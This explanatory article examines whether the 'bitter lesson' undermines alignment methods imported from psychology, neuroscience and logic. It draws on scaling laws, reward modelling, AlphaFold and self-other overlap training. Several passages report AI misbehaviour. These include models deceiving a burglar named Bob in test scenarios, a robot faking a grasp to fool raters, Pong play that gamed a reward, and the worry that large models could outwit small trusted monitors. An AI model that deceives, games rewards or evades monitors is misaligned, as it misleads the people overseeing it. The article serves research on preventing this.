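# Whether the bitter lesson counts against alignment methods imported from other disciplines

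## The bitter lesson and the argument against imported alignment methods

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that use growing amounts of computation have in the long run outperformed methods that build in researchers' own understanding of a subject. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who received the 2024 Turing Award, named it in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He called the lesson bitter because the approach that succeeded was rarely the one researchers had favoured.

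Some people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, apply the bitter lesson to their own field. Alignment researchers borrow ideas from psychology, neuroscience, philosophy and formal logic. The critics argue that if knowledge put in by hand has lost to computation in one branch of AI after another, these imported methods will lose as well. This argument conflates several claims that need separate evidence.

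### Compute, training and alignment

In AI, compute means the arithmetic that a computer performs, usually counted in floating-point operations (single calculations on numbers with a decimal point). Its price has fallen for decades. A common measure is the number of these operations a chip performs per second for each dollar of its price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks this figure, adjusted for inflation, for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI systems run. As the figure has risen, the cost of training AI systems has fallen.

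Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, compared Nvidia's P100 chip of 2016 with the company's recent GB300. The newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Most of the money goes to Nvidia, whose chips carry a high margin and deliver less performance per dollar than some custom designs.

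Most AI systems today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs fall short (the loss), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. *Scaling*, a textbook chapter from the French AI-safety centre CeSIA, describes how compute, parameters, data and loss change together. A larger network needs more arithmetic for each example, so the total compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples.

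Extra compute can go toward a larger network, more training data, or both. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised anyone with ten times the compute to make the network about five times larger and use twice the data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers concluded that this gave the networks too little data, and that both should grow by about 3.1 times. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which was trained with the same compute. Despite this disagreement, both groups found that loss falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by about the same proportion. This finding makes Sutton's claim plausible for current systems. Later work, which CeSIA also covers, found plateaus and sudden jumps on top of the smooth curve.

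Reinforcement learning uses a reward where other training uses a loss. The system acts and receives a score, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely. Loss and reward are both objectives, meaning quantities that a training process is set to lower or raise. Training does this with compute, but somebody still has to choose the quantity.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and developers usually build one in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of web pages, books and other human writing. It then continues text much as people would, and *A Bitter Lesson Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* stresses that this includes the deception and prejudice found in human writing. The second stage, post-training, turns the model into a usable assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions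 with human feedback* (2022), researchers at OpenAI described a method that became standard. People compare the model's answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The researchers said that the cost of this step was modest compared with pretraining, and that they were looking for "general and scalable methods" that would also work on future systems.

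Post-training has grown a good deal since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. More computing power in pretraining still helps. Who does the judging has also changed. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that an evaluator, usually an AI, now checks whether a model's actions fit a preference model or a written document (a "spec" or "constitution"), and the model receives rewards accordingly. OpenAI says this can work very well in the average case.

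Much of this work aims at alignment. In an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, defined alignment as ensuring that AI systems do what humans want. He admitted that the definition doesn't specify which humans, on which topics, or what "want" means. The other half of the field, capabilities research, is work on what systems can do, whether or not anybody wants them to do it.

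### Sutton's essay

Sutton draws his evidence from four areas of capabilities research. In chess, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible continuations. Most computer-chess researchers had worked on methods that used human understanding of the game. Sutton remembers them as poor losers who complained that brute force was not a general strategy and that people did not play chess that way.

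Go followed the same course twenty years later. Researchers had worked hard to avoid search by exploiting human knowledge of the game or its special features, and Sutton judges that all this work became "irrelevant, or worse" once programs could search effectively at scale. Go also showed the value of self-play, in which a program plays against itself to learn a value function, an estimate of how good a position is.

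His speech case begins with a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, of phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and of the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which estimate from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another and how each sound appears in the signal. The statistical entries needed much more computation, and they won. Over the following decades, statistical methods came to dominate the study of language by computer. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more data.

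Early computer vision programs looked for edges, generalized cylinders (simple solid shapes that combine to form an object) or SIFT features (hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image). Modern networks have dropped these but keep convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, and a few assumptions about which changes to an image leave its content the same. Critics of Sutton's history reply that convolution itself builds in human knowledge about images.

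Sutton draws a four-step pattern from these cases. Researchers try to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. A breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning.

He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as though the compute available to them were fixed, in which case using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. But far more compute becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. Epoch AI's figures show a 37-fold gain in compute per dollar over about nine years, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. Suppose a hand-built refinement improves a system as much as tripling its compute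 would. At that rate, the same budget would buy three times the compute in under three years, and a growing budget would do so sooner.

Sutton grants that the two approaches need not conflict, but he thinks they usually do in practice. Time spent on one can't be spent on the other, people grow attached to the approach they have invested in, and designs full of human knowledge become complicated in ways that make it harder for general methods to use them.

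Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit: search, which tries many possibilities and keeps the best, and learning, which adjusts a system from data or experience. He then goes beyond the history to claim that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe them, such as simple accounts of space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. He wants designers to build in only "meta-methods", procedures that can find and capture such complexity. This passage is the part of the essay closest to the dispute about alignment, because a person who writes a theory of human values into a machine is doing roughly what he warns against.

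CeSIA reads Sutton as warning only against engineering that encodes knowledge of one domain, not against engineering that makes better use of compute in general. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, took a great deal of invention, but on this reading it contains no particular knowledge of language. CeSIA also cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms account for only about 35% of the performance gains in language models, and more compute and data for the other 65%.

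Sutton does not discuss alignment in "The Bitter Lesson". The systems he describes play games, transcribe speech and recognise pictures, and in each case everybody already agreed on what counted as success. Anyone who wants to apply his lesson to alignment has to supply the steps that connect the two.

### The argument in numbered form

Those steps look like this:

1. In capabilities research, general methods that use growing computation overtook methods with built-in human knowledge.
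2. Alignment methods imported from other disciplines are methods with built-in human knowledge.
3. Alignment resembles capabilities research in the respects that matter.
4. So general methods that use growing computation will overtake imported alignment methods.

An imported method, here, is an alignment technique whose central idea comes from a discipline outside machine learning. One example is a psychologist's model of how people make mistaken choices, used to work out what they really want. Others are a moral theory written out as rules and a logician's proof that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must and must not do. The argument against imported methods is an analogy. If one of its premises fails, the conclusion loses its support, though it could still be true.

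Premise 1 is a historical claim, and the evidence for or against it is how much knowledge of chess, Go or images the builders of the winning systems still wrote into them. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, describes a case closer to alignment than Sutton's four, because the knowledge came from another science. DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system borrowed two ideas from the brain. It replayed its past experience, as the hippocampus does, and it learned from errors in predicted reward, a process that resembles the firing of some dopamine neurons. The transformer owes little to the brain, and by around 2020 many researchers had accepted that general methods with massive compute and data did better than hand-crafted details, brain-inspired or not.

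The Atari case also poses a problem for premise 2, which treats a method's foreign origin as settling how it will behave as compute grows. Learning from errors in predicted reward is called temporal-difference learning, and it is the general method for which Sutton is best known. An idea can have a counterpart in neuroscience and still improve with more compute. A better test is whether a method gives better results as compute increases while human effort per result stays fixed. Some imported ideas pass this test and others don't. Moral principles can be written as rules in code, which stay as good as their programmers made them, or as a document that a trained model applies, perhaps better as the model improves. Analysts can study the inside of a network by hand, or they can train other models to do it, an approach that *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* calls "most aligned with the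 bitter lesson". Proofs and models of human choice raise the same question, since people can write them or machines can search for them.

Premise 3 is the hardest to check, because it depends on which respects matter. Sutton's explanation requires that compute keep getting cheaper and that search and learning have a definite target. In Go the rules define the target, and a program can play itself millions of times, with a clear winner in each game. In alignment the target is what people want, and training can aim at it only through stand-ins such as a reward model. Overoptimisation occurs when training raises a stand-in's score so far that the quality behind it starts to fall, and extra compute then does harm. Experiments on overoptimisation therefore bear on premise 3, as do tests of whether supervision by weaker models improves as compute grows, and attempts to have AI systems do alignment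 research.

The essay in Asterisk locates the difference in the same place. It says modern AI has three ingredients: architectures, learning rules and training signals. General methods have largely solved the first two, it argues, while the question of which signals should drive the learning remains "deeply underexplored". The essay draws on Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. He divides the brain into a subsystem that learns and a mostly hardwired subsystem that steers the learning by issuing rewards, such as those for food, play and company. If researchers could work out how the steering subsystem makes people want to help one another, they might design rewards that do the same in a machine. The details of the theory are far from confirmed. The essay also concedes that the theory would have little to offer AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough for general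 intelligence, because nobody trains them the way Byrnes thinks the brain trains itself.

Irving draws the opposite conclusion from the history of theoretical computer science, where a single idea has more than once turned a hopeless problem into an easy one. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, rests on a small number of such ideas. He estimates that alignment has received a few thousand person-years of work, most of it on a handful of approaches. Complexity theorists, economists or cognitive scientists might see structure in the problem that its present researchers miss. This too is an analogy, and Irving accepts that every bet his institute is funding could fail. Still, it is fair to ask why chess and speech recognition should be a better guide to alignment than cryptography.

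Even if the conclusion is right, how much it matters in practice depends on timing. Sutton says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. An imported method that general methods will overtake in ten years may be worth having if the systems it is meant for arrive in three.

### Other claims made in the lesson's name

People also cite Sutton for three pieces of advice that are easy to confuse with the argument above. The first is to work on the safety problems that scale does not fix. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* recommends this because it found that around half of the safety benchmarks it covers closely track general capability. The second is to look for solutions to alignment that themselves scale with compute, a view that Brown presented in *High-Compute Alignment & Control* on behalf of his fellow researcher Stephen McAleer. The third is to try the simplest method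 before any complicated one. This idea motivates the proposal in *A Bitter Lesson Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* to train a model from the start on synthetic text in which AIs always behave well.

None of this advice rules out imported methods. A borrowed idea can be simple, address a problem that scale does not solve, and improve with more compute. The advice can also conflict, because the simplest method for a problem may gain nothing from extra compute. People also mean different things by scaling. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "methods that scale" among the company's principles, and defines them as methods that become more effective as models become more capable. A method could meet that definition and still need a great deal of human labour for every result.

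McAleer argues for heavy compute out of worry that a little alignment training at the end may teach a model to behave well only in situations that look like that training. McAleer also worries that larger models will eventually outwit the small, trusted models set to watch them. Brown shares the first worry but is less sure about the second, since checking work can be easier than doing it. If he is right, some alignment methods could lag far behind the systems they supervise and still work. A chess program that far behind its opponent would lose, so premise 3 may fail in this respect.

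## What counts as building in human knowledge

Premises 1 and 2 both depend on what it means to build knowledge into a system. People make decisions about every AI system. If all those decisions counted, the chess machine that beat Kasparov would be one of the methods that lost in Sutton's history, because people designed its special hardware and its search. If only hand-written answers counted, premise 2 would not apply to most alignment methods.

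### Five places where knowledge can enter

Take a program that plays Go. Its designers can put what they know into it at five points:

1. The solution itself: they write down how to play well, for instance which groups of stones to defend.
2. The architecture: they wire the network so that it treats a pattern of stones alike wherever on the board it appears.
3. The data: they train the network on records of games between strong players.
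4. The objective: they set training to raise the chance of winning, and not the margin of victory.
5. The check on results: they decide what will show that the program plays well, such as matches against professionals.

Sutton mainly objects to building knowledge into the solution. The chess knowledge, the phonemes and the model of the vocal tract all described how to do the task, and he sums up the mistake as "building in how we think we think". He is less consistent about architecture. He lists space and symmetries among the things to leave out, yet he doesn't object to modern vision networks using convolution and certain invariances, and an invariance is a kind of symmetry. Perhaps he means only that these networks contained less knowledge than the programs they replaced.

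Sutton counts the huge training sets of speech recognition in favour of the general methods, even though people spoke the words on the recordings. He doesn't discuss who should choose an objective or check the results, since everybody already agreed on both in his cases. So his essay supports premise 2 for alignment methods that write the answer into the system, such as a moral code in program rules, but supports it much less for methods that supply examples, an objective or a check.

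### Convolution and Brooks's reply

A convolutional layer with a 3-by-3 filter uses the same nine parameters at every position in an image. A layer that connected each pixel of a 224-by-224 image separately to each point of an equally large output would need about 2.5 billion parameters. This reduction relies on something people knew in advance, that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the image.

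The roboticist Rodney Brooks opened *A Better Lesson*, a reply he posted about a week after Sutton's essay, with the example of convolution. He thought it pedantic to make a network learn for itself what convolution builds in, and estimated that this would increase the compute needed for learning by many orders of magnitude. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) adds that no amount of compute then available would have let the plain networks of the 1990s classify ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Basic recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time, also did far worse than transformers at modelling language, even with much more compute and data. Arguably, then, most advances came from inventing structures that could make use of more compute. On CeSIA's reading of his essay, Sutton could accept that. Convolution is harder for him to accommodate because it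 relies on a fact about images.

Brooks argues more broadly that human work has only moved to other parts of the process. He describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make that error, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network lacked colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same colour under different light. Engineers could collect and label enough images to teach it this ability, but Brooks says that doing so builds in knowledge just as much as writing a colour-constancy stage would. He says that designing a network's architecture and training regime for each problem also builds in knowledge. He calls the claim that people are no longer involved "sleight of hand", and wants researchers to count everything a method requires, including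 human ingenuity, money and electricity.

He is right that the work moves, but where it moves affects what more compute can do. More compute doesn't improve a hand-written colour stage, while a collection of labelled images can train every larger network that comes later. His argument from hardware has also held up poorly. He cited computer architects who saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year towards twenty. Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia chips gives a doubling time of about 14 months.

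A reader commented under Brooks's post that the trick is to encode knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution comes close to this, but hand-designed features such as SIFT restricted a program to the patterns that researchers had anticipated, as the engineer Lance Martin (2025) puts it. Martin also quotes a talk by Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI, who advises researchers to add the structure that their present compute and data require and remove it later, because "these shortcuts will bottleneck further improvement". On this view, an imported method can be sensible for now if its designers can take it out again.

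### What AlphaFold 3 removed

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for more than 50 years nobody could reliably predict the shape from the chain. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that changed this. In a blind contest in 2020, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 angstroms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 angstroms). The next best entry's was 2.8 angstroms.

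AlphaFold 2's designers built much biology and geometry into the network. It takes in related sequences from other organisms because these contain evolutionary clues about which parts of a protein touch. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and updates the entries in triangles, since the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. It represents each amino acid as a rigid body with a position and an orientation. Its final stage is equivariant, meaning that rotating the input rotates the output in the same way, and a training penalty discouraged chemically impossible shapes.

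Building in more physics would not necessarily have improved protein structure prediction. Jumper and colleagues describe an older line of work that simulated the forces between atoms. In principle it could have used any amount of compute, but it proved very difficult for even moderately sized proteins, partly because the simulations took too much computation and partly because researchers could not model the forces accurately enough.

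Less than three years later, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) removed much of this in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. They wanted one system that could also handle DNA, RNA, ions and small drug-like molecules, and a representation made for amino acids was an awkward fit. They replaced the rigid bodies, side-chain angles, equivariance and chemical penalties with diffusion, in which a network learns to remove random noise from data (here, the positions of atoms) and then produces a structure by starting from noise. They also cut the processing of related sequences to four blocks. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than the older AlphaFold-Multimer on single proteins, and markedly more so on antibodies bound to their targets.

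A 2024 review, *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2 are changing structural biology*, concludes that AlphaFold 3's new structure module drops almost everything people believed had made AlphaFold 2 successful. Abramson and colleagues had already noticed that simplifying AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced accuracy only slightly. But they left the table of pairs and its 48 processing blocks largely unchanged.

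AlphaFold 3 also regained some of the discarded knowledge through its training data. Diffusion models tend to invent plausible structure where a protein has none, so the team added predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, which had the hand-built geometry, to the training set. The new system learned from them to leave such regions loose. On ten RNA targets, where data are scarce, AlphaFold 3 still fell short of the best entry that had help from human experts.

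It is unclear whether the triangle updates will be dropped too. Each update considers every possible third amino acid for every pair, so computation grows with the cube of the chain's length, and researchers have good reason to drop the updates if they can. The model in *SimpleFold* (2025) uses only standard transformer blocks, without triangle updates, a table of pairs or equivariance. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) defends one of the two triangle updates and compares it with a transformer that has neither, though that transformer still receives information about pairs from the related sequences.

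The record on premise 1 is mixed. DeepMind discarded the parts of AlphaFold that tied the network to amino acids, much as Sutton and Chung would have predicted, but kept other parts that worked just as well for other molecules. Every version also depended on protein structures that experimenters had determined one at a time, with months to years of work on each. By 2021 they had determined structures for around 100,000 unique proteins.

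### Language models and Sutton's doubts

Language models are a harder case still, because they use enormous amounts of compute and learn from what people wrote. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that people cite his essay to justify scaling these models up. Sutton called it an interesting question whether they are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they clearly turn massive computation into better results, up to the limits of the internet, but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

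His reasoning is that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen if it acts. Nothing in that kind of training defines a right thing to say, so the model can't find out in use whether it was wrong. A reinforcement learner has a reward and can test its beliefs against what follows. Patel replied that developers could start from human text and then let the model learn from experience, and that reinforcement learning applied to language models had already produced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton granted that mathematics is different, because a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He also granted, as in his essay, that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said that in practice it always had been.

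The combination Patel described has kept working, as the growing gains from post-training show. But Sutton's forecast is about a different kind of system, so another year of progress in language models can't settle whether he is right.

Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, asks whose knowledge the lesson is about. Sutton's essay concerns the knowledge of the researchers who build a system and leaves out the people whose writing goes into the training data. Rogers thinks the comparison with chess and Go misled people. A game program can generate as much data as it likes by playing, whereas somebody has to write a text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Synthetic text still depends on people, because the model that produces it learned from them. She compares selecting training data to raise scores on chosen benchmarks with the old practice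 of writing hundreds of language patterns by hand.

She thinks people will always have to contribute in areas where human knowledge is a large part of what a system models. She contrasts these with physics and abstract logic, where a system can get answers from the world or from a proof. Human values surely belong in the first group, so if she is right, alignment will need some form of human input however much compute is available.

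The argument against imported methods runs into trouble whether or not the human text used to train language models counts as built-in knowledge. If it does, today's most capable general systems depend on built-in knowledge, and premise 1 holds for them only if Sutton's forecast comes true. If it doesn't, then people's comparisons of answers, which also reach a model as training data, don't count either, and premise 2 fails for methods that rely on those comparisons.

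### Three questions to ask of a method

The Atari system already suggested that a method's discipline of origin is a poor guide to how it responds to compute, and the cases above bear this out. Computer-vision researchers designed SIFT features themselves, and those features stopped improving. The triangle updates came from elementary geometry and survived a redesign that threw out most of the special machinery around them. Three questions separate the cases better:

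1. Where does the human knowledge enter: the solution, the architecture, the data, the objective or the check?
2. Do results improve with compute while human effort stays fixed?
3. Does the structure obstruct general methods, so that developers would have to remove it before they could benefit from more search or learning?

The table applies these questions to five alignment methods. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Researchers who trace circuits by hand work out which parts of a network perform a particular computation.

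| Method | Where knowledge enters | Better with compute at fixed human effort? | Obstructs general methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on paired comparisons | Data and objective | Up to a point, then overoptimisation sets in | No |
| Debate | Check on results | Intended to be, if better debaters make the truth easier to judge | No |
| Written constitution | Objective | Probably, since a stronger model can apply the same text to harder cases | Little |
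| Hand-coded ethics | Solution itself | No | Yes, wherever the rules miss a case |
| Hand-traced circuits | Check on results | No, each new network needs new labour | No |

None of these answers comes from measurement, and the ones for debate and the constitution are closer to hopes. Still, only hand-coded ethics fits Sutton's description on all three counts. Tracing circuits by hand does not scale and could, at worst, become too slow to be useful. But it doesn't change the trained network, so it can't hold back a general method the way hand-written chess knowledge did.

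### A worked case: self-other overlap

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), at the company AE Studio, took the idea for *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* from neuroscience. Some theories of empathy hold that the brain represents oneself and other people in partly the same way. People who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more of this overlap in the anterior insula, a brain region involved in empathy. People with psychopathic traits show less overlap when they respond to pain, and are more likely to deceive. The researchers reasoned that a language model might deceive less if it represented itself and others more alike.

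They turned this into a training objective. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in who is involved. In one prompt the model plans to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself, and in the other a character named Bob plans the theft and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. They ran the model on both prompts and recorded its activations, the numbers passing through the network, at one chosen layer. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two sets of activations, (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)², where a₁ to aₙ come from the prompt about the model itself and b₁ to bₙ from the prompt about Bob. They then adjusted the model's parameters to reduce this loss using gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method for training neural networks.

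In the test, the model is in a house with Bob, a burglar. One room holds a cheap object and another holds an expensive one that they both want. Bob asks which room the expensive object is in, and sending him to the cheap one counts as deception. The researchers fine-tuned three models, five times each, and tested each fine-tuned model on 250 prompts with items and rooms that had not appeared in fine-tuning. They also tried asking the model to be honest. In another scenario, "Treasure Hunt", the model can mislead Bob in a competitive search, and all three models did so almost every time before fine-tuning.

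| Model and parameters | Deceptive answers before | When asked to be honest | After fine-tuning | "Treasure Hunt" after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

These effects are large, and in the two bigger models, but not in Mistral, they carried over to a situation the training prompts did not describe. Mistral's starting deception rate also seems to depend on the details of the test. The researchers added a phrase to its prompts so that it would deceive more often than chance, and an earlier workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives a fall in its deception rate from 95.2% to 15.9%.

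The results also have a less flattering possible explanation. A model that treats Bob's question as its own will name the room with the valuable object, which in this test is the honest answer. It may have learned to name that room whoever asks, without becoming more honest about anything else. The tests can't fully separate these explanations, and Carauleanu and colleagues accept that their scenarios are simplified. They list tests on sleeper agents, models that conceal their intent over long periods, as future work.

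The team also tested the idea outside language, on a small simulated agent that earned rewards for luring another agent into a trap. They fine-tuned it to increase overlap while keeping the reward for deception, and it then behaved much more like an agent with no incentive to deceive.

Judged by the three questions, the neuroscience enters through the objective, a smaller amount of hand work goes into the prompts and the choice of layer, and the model learns the rest in training. The same idea can take a form that scales much worse. Empathic Deep Q-Learning, an earlier method, also has an agent consider another's perspective, but Carauleanu and colleagues say it relies on hand-coded mechanisms that limit how far it can scale. They have an interest in that comparison because theirs is the rival method, but it shows that empathy research can lead to methods of either kind.

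The evidence on compute is encouraging but limited. Fine-tuning all three models five times took about 65 minutes on a single Nvidia A100 chip, and deception fell furthest in the largest model. But the models also differ in developer and training, so the pattern could have other causes. A proper test would run the same procedure on several sizes of one model family.

The method does not obstruct general methods either, since it adds a loss to ordinary training and leaves the architecture alone. The danger is overoptimisation, because overlap is a stand-in for honesty, and a model that could no longer tell itself from other people would be useless for many tasks. The researchers added a term to keep the simulated agent's behaviour close to the original, but did not do so for the language models. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of a chatbot's abilities, held steady for Mistral but fell from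 8.81 to 8.40 for Gemma and from 8.96 to 8.5 for CalmeRys. The team also asked each model where Bob thought an object was when Bob had seen it in a different place. Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, while CalmeRys, whose deception had fallen furthest, dropped from 100% to 95.2%.

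## Human preferences in learned reward models and in models from psychology

The best evidence for the bitter lesson within alignment is the history of the reward model. Designers of reinforcement learning systems used to write a formula for the reward or pick tasks that came with one, such as winning at Go. Tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg don't come with a reward, and a simple formula that roughly captures such a task often lets a robot score well while doing something its designer didn't want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people which of two pieces of behaviour they preferred and trained a neural network to learn the reward from their answers. Earlier researchers had tried similar ideas on smaller problems, some of them with hand-coded features. The 2017 team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, claimed the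 first evidence that the approach could be used economically with the most advanced reinforcement learning systems of the time.

### From comparisons to scores

The method has three steps, which run at the same time:

1. The system acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them, in which case the researchers drop the pair.
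3. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the choices people have made so far.

The third step needs a rule that turns two scores into a prediction about which clip a person will pick. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards that the model gives to clips A and B, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

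If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is about 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The loss for one comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gave to the clip the person picked. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person picks B, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. Gradient descent then raises the score of the chosen clip and lowers the other. The gradient on the scores is proportional to 1 − P, so it is about 2.7 times as large when the person picks B, the less likely choice. Over hundreds of comparisons, the kinds of behaviour that people like end up with higher scores, and the network can score clips that nobody has judged.

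The researchers added the assumption that one answer in ten was random, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. In the example, this lowers the prediction for A from 73% to 71% and keeps it from exceeding 95%, however large the gap in scores. Without this assumption, a single slip on an obvious pair could produce a very large loss.

The model of human choice used in reward modelling came from outside machine learning. The psychometrician L. L. Thurstone introduced a scientific approach to paired comparison in 1927, and Bradley and Terry published their statistical model in 1952. Psychologists know a general form of the Bradley–Terry formula as the Luce–Shepard choice rule, and Elo chess ratings work similarly. So reward modelling, the most successful general method in alignment, relies on an imported theory of human choice. The theory assumes only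 that each option has a hidden value and that people choose the better option more reliably as the gap in value widens. A neural network learns everything else, including what people value.

### Learned rewards against hand-written ones

With 700 human comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues came close to the results of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. On seven Atari games they used 5,500 comparisons per game, and their system matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but fell well short on others. The contractors who made the comparisons needed between 30 minutes and five hours for each task, and they judged less than 1% of what the system did. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, though, while the results the researchers compared it with are averages of three or five runs.

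The most direct comparison with built-in knowledge involves a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, reports that a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons by one person, which took less than an hour. Members of the team also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip. Their formula multiplied the speed of the backward roll by a factor that rose with the robot's height, its backward slide and a measure of how hard its joints were working. The robot trained on that formula also did the flip, but the researchers found it "a lot less elegant". This evidence is a footnote with two animations, and the people who invented the learned method judged the result, so it is more an illustration than a test.

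The "Ant" robot is a better-controlled case. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and it learned significantly better from their choices than from those of a simulated judge that applied the task's true reward. The true reward already included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but the bonus was less useful than the instructions to the contractors.

The method's failures came from the human raters as often as from the network. Raters found short clips of the game Q*bert confusing, and the system never learned to beat its first level from human feedback. A robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training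 instead of throughout, and the system sometimes learned to play endless volleys in Pong, avoiding losing points but not trying to score. This is an early example of overoptimisation, and it shows that people have to keep judging as the system improves.

These experiments give limited evidence about the effect of compute, because Christiano and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but not the size of the networks or the length of training at a fixed number of comparisons. They estimated that one Atari run used about $25 of compute and 5,000 comparisons, which would cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were close, they expected little benefit from reducing the labour further. Compute has since become much cheaper while human labour has not, so developers now have a strong reason to replace the raters.

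### Reward models for language models

OpenAI's 2022 method for training language models kept this design, but people compared whole answers to a prompt instead of clips of a robot. Researchers had already found that models trained on people's comparisons of summaries wrote better summaries than much larger models trained only on examples. Scaling up training on examples was therefore not enough to match a better training objective.

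By September 2026, AI evaluators did most of this rating at OpenAI, guided by a preference model or a written document. For mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, developers can reward correct results without a preference model. People's comparisons still shape the preference model, but each comparison now affects far more training than in 2017.

Sutton would predict this pattern. Designers stopped writing down what good behaviour looks like, collected judgements instead, and then found ways to use more compute to get more out of each judgement. Premise 2 fits this pattern badly, because the successful method imported its central formula from statistics and psychology. Nobody has shown that a richer theory of how people choose would have done worse. Finding out requires comparing theories of choice directly with learned models, which researchers have done in both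 alignment and psychology.

### Assuming how people make mistakes

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers observe someone's actions and compute the reward that would best explain them. This requires a rule that connects what a person wants with what they do. The usual rule is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward the person could expect after taking that action and acting as well as possible from then on. If there are only two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with Q in place of the score. Under this rule, people make mistakes only at random, and the more reward a mistake would lose, the less often they make it.

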